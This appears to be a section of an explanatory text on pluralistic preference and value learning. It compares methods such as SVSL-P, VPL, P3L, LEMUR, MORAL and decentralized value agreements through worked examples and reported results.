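Some groups also ended up with the same policy as another group, which makes sense here because policy 2 is best for a wide range of weights. The paper's plots also show groups whose policy is slightly worse than one the algorithm had learned for a weighting that no group used. Those groups could adopt the better policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask whether training could concentrate on the groups' own weights. A simple way to do this would be to stop asking questions near the end of training, fix the groups and their weights, and spend the remaining steps improving their policies.

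## Other ways to represent differing values

SVSL-P assigns each person to one of a few groups, so some people share weights that don't quite fit them. Researchers have also tried estimating weights for each person, replacing named values with numerical profiles, treating each person as a separate objective, and letting weights change with the situation. These methods require different input from people, and some produce results that nobody can interpret as values.

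### One set of weights per person

The most direct alternative is to estimate each person's weights separately and group people later, if at all. In their article on individuals, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first use comparisons to learn what each value means, then infer each person's weights from their behaviour, without asking more questions. The second step is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains observed behaviour.

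The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, calculates a policy for them, and compares that policy's average total on each value with the person's. Suppose the policy takes the direct street, worth (−4, −3) in promptness and safety, while the person takes the detour, worth (−7, 0). The person gives up 3 points of promptness to gain 3 points of safety, so the algorithm raises the safety weight and lowers the promptness weight. It repeats this until the policy behaves like the person.

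In the firefighter simulation, the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones for all six weightings the researchers tried, and they predicted at least 99% of preferences between random trajectories. But the researchers gave the algorithm each firefighter's exact policy, which is equivalent to observing their choices indefinitely. A few observed trips per person would give noisier estimates. The method also assumes that people act on their values, so a resident who takes the direct street because she doesn't know about the safer detour would seem to care little about safety.

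A newcomer only has to provide a record of behaviour, and adding one person leaves everyone else's weights unchanged. Grouping people by their weights afterwards is riskier. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *VACS*, do this for a panel of AI agents with k-means clustering, which puts agents with similar weights together. In the Shanghai road network, the same procedure could separate drivers who behave alike:

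| Driver | Weight on sustainability | Weight on comfort | Weight on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The first driver ignores sustainability and the third ignores efficiency, but the three drivers' average fuel use, comfort and travel time differ by less than 1%, because fast roads also save fuel. Clustering people by their choices, as SVSL does, would tend to put these drivers in the same group.

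### Agreements that people are willing to accept

Lera-Leri and colleagues (2024) combine individual value systems into a single consensus, using the same family of standards as Abia and colleagues. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, object that one consensus may represent people badly and that nobody can reject it. In their method, people form groups around agreements they are willing to accept.

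Each person supplies a table that scores every option on every value, and a set of weights. They also set one limit on how far an agreed table may differ from their own, and another for the weights. Because the tables can differ, the method doesn't assume that everyone means the same thing by each value. The residents who think safety means driving slowly could form a group with their own definition.

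If a person gives an option a score of s on some value, and that value a weight of w, the person's dissatisfaction with an agreed score of x is

((x − s) / (1 − w))².

People therefore resist changes most on the values they care about. In the paper's example, four friends rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a seven-point scale, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If they all joined one group, the score that minimizes their total dissatisfaction would be about 3.1, below the plain average of 3.5, because the second friend has about half of the influence. This gives people a reason to exaggerate their weights, since someone who claims 0.9 has 25 times as much influence on the agreed score as someone who claims 0.5.

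The groups form in three repeated steps:

1. The algorithm links two people if the distance between their positions is below both people's limits.
2. Each person moves towards the people they are linked to, while a second force pulls them back towards their original position. This second force weakens over time.
3. The algorithm checks all the links again, removing some and adding others.

People who remain connected end up with the same table and weights. In principle, they could do all this without a central server, which would help protect sensitive answers, but in the tests everyone had access to everyone else's position at every step.

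The published rule also doesn't guarantee that people stay within their limits, because it checks how far apart people are now, not how far each has moved. Suppose four people give safety the same weight, rate the car at 1, 3, 5 and 7, and accept differences of up to 2.5. Each is close enough to the next to be linked, so their ratings gradually converge to 4. The first and last people have then moved by 3 points, more than the 2.5 they accepted.

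Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 participants in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. The consultation had six policy options and five values, including cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination. Earlier researchers had estimated each participant's value system from their choices and the reasons they gave. Nobody had asked the participants how much they would concede, so Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues set limits on concessions themselves, based on the distances between participants.

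Setting the limits to the largest distance between any two participants put everyone in one group. Setting them to the median distance produced eight groups and reduced the average distance between members' weights from 0.25 to 0.08. Tighter limits produced 45 groups, many with a single member. The researchers prefer the eight-group solution. One of its groups ranks becoming the country's sustainable energy provider first among the six options, and another ranks it last, so a single consensus would have hidden this conflict.

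They also report that people were much more satisfied with the eight agreements than with the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. This is unsurprising, since eight agreements should fit people better than one, and the new method maximises the same measure of satisfaction used in the comparison.

In a second test, the members were 36 European countries, with data from a 2017 survey. At the median limit they split into two groups: a mainly Eastern European one, which included Italy and Portugal and gave more weight to religiosity, and a mainly Western European one, which gave more weight to permissiveness. According to the paper, the more religious group also takes the more favourable view of divorce and of same-sex couples as parents. This is so unlikely that the researchers probably swapped the labels. Readers can spot such a mistake only because the agreements use named values.

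A newcomer has to supply a complete value system, which for the energy policies means a table with 30 entries. This is feasible for six policies but not for thousands of possible car trips.

### Profiles without named values

A model can describe each person with a list of numbers instead of assigning them to a group, which lets people differ by degree. Poddar and colleagues did this in 2024 with variational preference learning (VPL). One neural network turns a fixed number of a person's answers into a profile, and a reward model takes the profile as an input alongside the trajectory. The training data must show which answers came from the same person. VPL can also undergo posterior collapse, in which the reward model learns to ignore the profiles and predicts the same rewards for everyone.

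Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, propose a method called P3L that can learn from anonymous answers:

1. A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector. It trains without preference labels, by learning to give similar vectors to partly hidden copies of the same trajectory.
2. For every answer in the dataset, the algorithm subtracts the vector of the rejected trajectory from that of the preferred one.
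3. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these differences vary most. The algorithm keeps each direction and its opposite, since people may prefer either.
4. A new user answers some comparisons, and the algorithm gives more weight to the directions that predict the answers well.
5. The weighted directions define a reward for that user, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on it.

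In step 4, each direction's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the user's answers. Suppose the first direction gives every answer a probability of 0.8 and its opposite gives 0.2, while the second direction and its opposite both give 0.5. The four weights are 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting each opposite's weight leaves 0.3 on the first direction and 0 on the second. The formula works for any number of answers, while VPL needs a new model for each number.

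The anonymous answers have little effect on the directions found in step 3, so it matters little there that the divided town and the indifferent town produced the same pooled data. Reversing an answer flips the sign of a difference vector, which doesn't change its size along any direction. The answers affect the directions only through the average difference, which principal component analysis normally subtracts first and which is near zero when people are evenly divided. The directions therefore mostly describe how trajectories differ. The information about a person's preferences comes from that person's own answers in step 4.

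Kalra and colleagues also test a version that uses information about who gave each answer to train the vectors in step 1. The table shows how well each method did for simulated users. The first three rows give the share of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Task | Single reward | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, identities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 70% | 67% | 79% | 85% |
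| Robot arm with four goals | 55% | 52% | 94% | 93% |
| Kitchen robot with four tasks | 55% | 52% | 72% | 78% |
| Kitchen robot: policy completes the user's task | 0% | 10% | 5% | 66% |

Anonymous P3L predicts 72% of choices in the kitchen, but its policies complete the user's preferred task only 5% of the time. SVSL has a similar problem in the firefighter task. VPL is close to random guessing on two of the tasks, which suggests that its profiles collapsed. These tests therefore don't show how well such profiles can work.

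P3L's best results are for types of users missing from its training data. Kalra and colleagues left out one type of user during training, then gave each method 30 of that user's answers. Anonymous P3L correctly predicted 78% of further choices in the highway task and 94% in the robot-arm task, while VPL predicted about 42% in both. However, each simulated user's choices depended on only one objective, so the tests don't show how P3L would handle someone who balances several.

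The directions have no names, and a single direction can easily mix speed with comfort. A researcher who watches trajectories from both ends of one might therefore be wrong to conclude that it represents speed. A town council could not learn what a resident values from her score of 0.3 on the first direction.

### Each person as an objective

LEMUR, by Adikari and colleagues, replaces promptness and safety in the reward vector with a separate reward for each teacher. It trains six policies on different weightings of the teachers, and each teacher can then choose the policy that suits them best.

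Suppose one teacher is hurried and the other cautious. Weightings of the two teachers correspond to promptness weights between 0.3 and 0.7, which is enough to find policies A, B and C from the earlier example. The algorithm doesn't search more extreme weightings that neither teacher wants. But equal weights may not give the teachers equal influence. If the cautious teacher answers more consistently, and the reward learned from their answers is therefore on twice the scale, equal weights correspond to a promptness weight of 0.43 instead of 0.5.

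By default, LEMUR needs rough information about how each teacher weighs the underlying objectives, because each question uses a weighting close to the teacher's own. Adikari and colleagues also tried a version that learns a single score per teacher and doesn't need this information. It still found good compromises, but its results were somewhat worse and varied more between runs.

On a simulated hopping robot, LEMUR's policies had a hypervolume of 3.67 million, compared with 2.27 million for Pb-MORL, which pooled the teachers' conflicting answers. The difference was within about one standard deviation on the other three tasks.

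Adikari and colleagues also measured how well a single policy can serve both teachers, which hypervolume doesn't show. They used a welfare score that gives two thirds of the weight to the teacher who does worse. On a running robot, the best compromise scored 4,886 with LEMUR and 3,313 with Pb-MORL. When the researchers increased the conflict by changing the teachers' weights from (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), LEMUR's returns stayed within 10% of those of an agent trained on the true rewards.

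Training one policy per teacher and averaging the parameters of their neural networks would take less computation, but this failed to produce a compromise on the same robot. Weighting the two networks equally earned the first teacher about 820 points, while weighting the first at 80% and the second at 20% earned about 2,330. The averaged network doesn't behave like a compromise between the two policies, so compromise policies need their own training.

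*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already learned a separate reward function for each expert, but from demonstrations. Another person then compares pairs of trajectories to decide how much each expert's reward should count in training a single policy. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible weightings and picks the pair of sampled trajectories for which either answer would rule out many weightings.

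In one test, an agent had 75 steps to save six people and spend any remaining time at a fire extinguisher. After 25 answers, MORAL's agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. An agent trained with Christiano's method on 1,000 answers saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps there. MORAL also had 50 demonstrations and a hand-written reward for using the extinguisher, so its advantage comes only partly from better questions.

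The experts' rewards limit what the final answers can change. In a delivery task, both experts avoided breaking vases. The researchers then gave 25 answers that always favoured the trajectory with more broken vases, but the agent still broke fewer as training went on. This stops a malicious respondent from overriding a norm the experts share, but it would also stop a newcomer from correcting a mistake all the experts made.

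With MORAL, whoever answers the final questions chooses the compromise before training ends, whereas LEMUR lets people see what six finished policies do before choosing one. A newcomer to LEMUR can use one of these policies immediately, but must answer hundreds of questions to influence what the policies do. Both methods show whose preferences a reward represents, but not which values explain those preferences.

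### Weights that depend on the situation

All these methods assume that each person's priorities stay the same. Suppose Ana has a promptness weight of 0.7 on the way to work and 0.3 on Sundays. If her answers are split evenly between the two kinds of trip, the best-fitting single weight is about 0.5, so she appears indifferent between the direct street and the detour. Her two sets of preferences cancel out, just as the hurried and cautious residents' preferences did in the pooled data.

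In their 2025 proposal on context, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep a shared meaning for each value but let a person's weights vary:

score = w(context) · r(option).

One network learns the reward vector r for everyone. Each person has their own network, which turns features of the situation, such as the trip's purpose or the time of day, into weights. Every overall comparison therefore needs a record of its context.

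A flexible network might give Ana different weights at 9:00 and 9:01. To prevent this, the researchers suggest allowing only a few contexts, which an algorithm could find by clustering or express as rules. A rule such as "on business trips, time has a weight of 0.7" would be easy to read and dispute. The proposal includes no experiments.

Contexts can also change during a trip. In their article on individuals, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a driver may normally prefer efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. The algorithm would then have to weight the reward at each step, because totals for the whole trip don't show where the car used fuel.

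Dividing the data by context leaves less for each one. A traveller who answers nine questions about three kinds of trip gives only three answers about each. One solution would be to assume that all members of a group have the same weights and that those weights change with context in the same way. A newcomer could then join the group after answering questions about only some of the contexts.

### When a few groups are enough

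The table compares what each method needs and produces.

| Method | What people provide | Result | Readable as values? | What a newcomer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVSL-P | Comparisons on each value and overall | A few weightings, each with a policy | Yes | Answers questions and joins the best-fitting group |
| Individual weights | Comparisons on each value, then behaviour | One weighting per person | Yes, unless values are closely correlated | Provides a record of behaviour |
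| Single consensus | A complete value system | One value system for everybody | Yes | Accepts the consensus or waits for a new one |
| Decentralized agreements | A complete value system and limits on concessions | Groups with their own meanings and weights | Yes | Supplies the same information and looks for a group |
| VPL | A fixed number of comparisons, with identities | A numerical profile and reward for each person | No | Answers the fixed number of comparisons |
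| P3L | Comparisons, which can be anonymous | Shared directions and a reward for each user | No | Answers about 30 comparisons |
| LEMUR | Hundreds of comparisons per teacher | A reward per teacher and six policies | No | Picks a policy or answers hundreds of comparisons |
| MORAL | Demonstrations, then 25 comparisons from one person | One policy | No | Answers comparisons to adjust the policy |
| Weights that depend on context | Comparisons with a record of the context | Weights for each person and context | Yes, if there are few contexts | Answers questions in several contexts |

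None of these papers compares its method with SVSL or SVSL-P. Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR against MORAL and Pb-MORL, Kalra and colleagues tested P3L against VPL, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested their agreements against a single consensus. The teams used different tasks and measures, so the results don't show whether groups or individual profiles work better for the same people.

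With few answers per person, finding someone's group is easier than estimating their weights. Suppose a hurried resident, with a promptness weight of 0.7, chooses between the direct street and the detour nine times. If we assign her to the group, hurried or cautious, that matches most of her answers, we choose the right one 96% of the time. An estimate of her weight from the same answers has a standard error of about 0.13, and reducing it to 0.05 would take more than 60 answers.

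Still, the group may not serve her any better. Suppose the rewards are known and a taxi can follow policy A, B or C. Estimating her own weight leads to her best policy, A, only 65% of the time, but nearly all the mistakes lead to B, which is just 0.3 points worse for her. If she joins the wrong group, she gets C, which is 4 points worse than A. On average, she loses about 0.1 points with either approach.

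A resident who weighs the two values equally does much worse with groups than with individual weights. He loses 1.5 points whether he gets A from the hurried group or C from the cautious one, while nine answers about his own priorities would get him B 82% of the time. With more than two values, individual weights take more answers to estimate, which makes groups more attractive.

The stronger argument for using groups is that they make policies easier to justify publicly. A council can publish two or three weightings, explain which traffic policy follows from each, and let residents challenge them. It can't hold a useful debate about 10,000 individual profiles, especially if the numbers in them are unlabelled. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) add in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a system's ability to predict what individuals want doesn't by itself show that it represents the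 disagreement in a population.

They also show how a good overall fit can hide mistakes about groups. In their example, one half of the population chooses an option 80% of the time and the other half 20%. A model that swaps the two halves is wrong about both but still predicts the overall share of 50% perfectly. Dividing the population into smaller groups doesn't necessarily help, because having fewer people in each group makes the estimates less certain.

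A few named groups are therefore the better choice when people must discuss a decision and share its result, as with the rules for a town's buses. They are also better when each person answers only a few questions. Individual profiles make more sense for a taxi app that collects many choices from each passenger and can adjust the driving for each one, particularly if some passengers have unusual priorities. The app could also start new passengers with the weights of the group that fits them best, then move towards their own weights as they make more trips.
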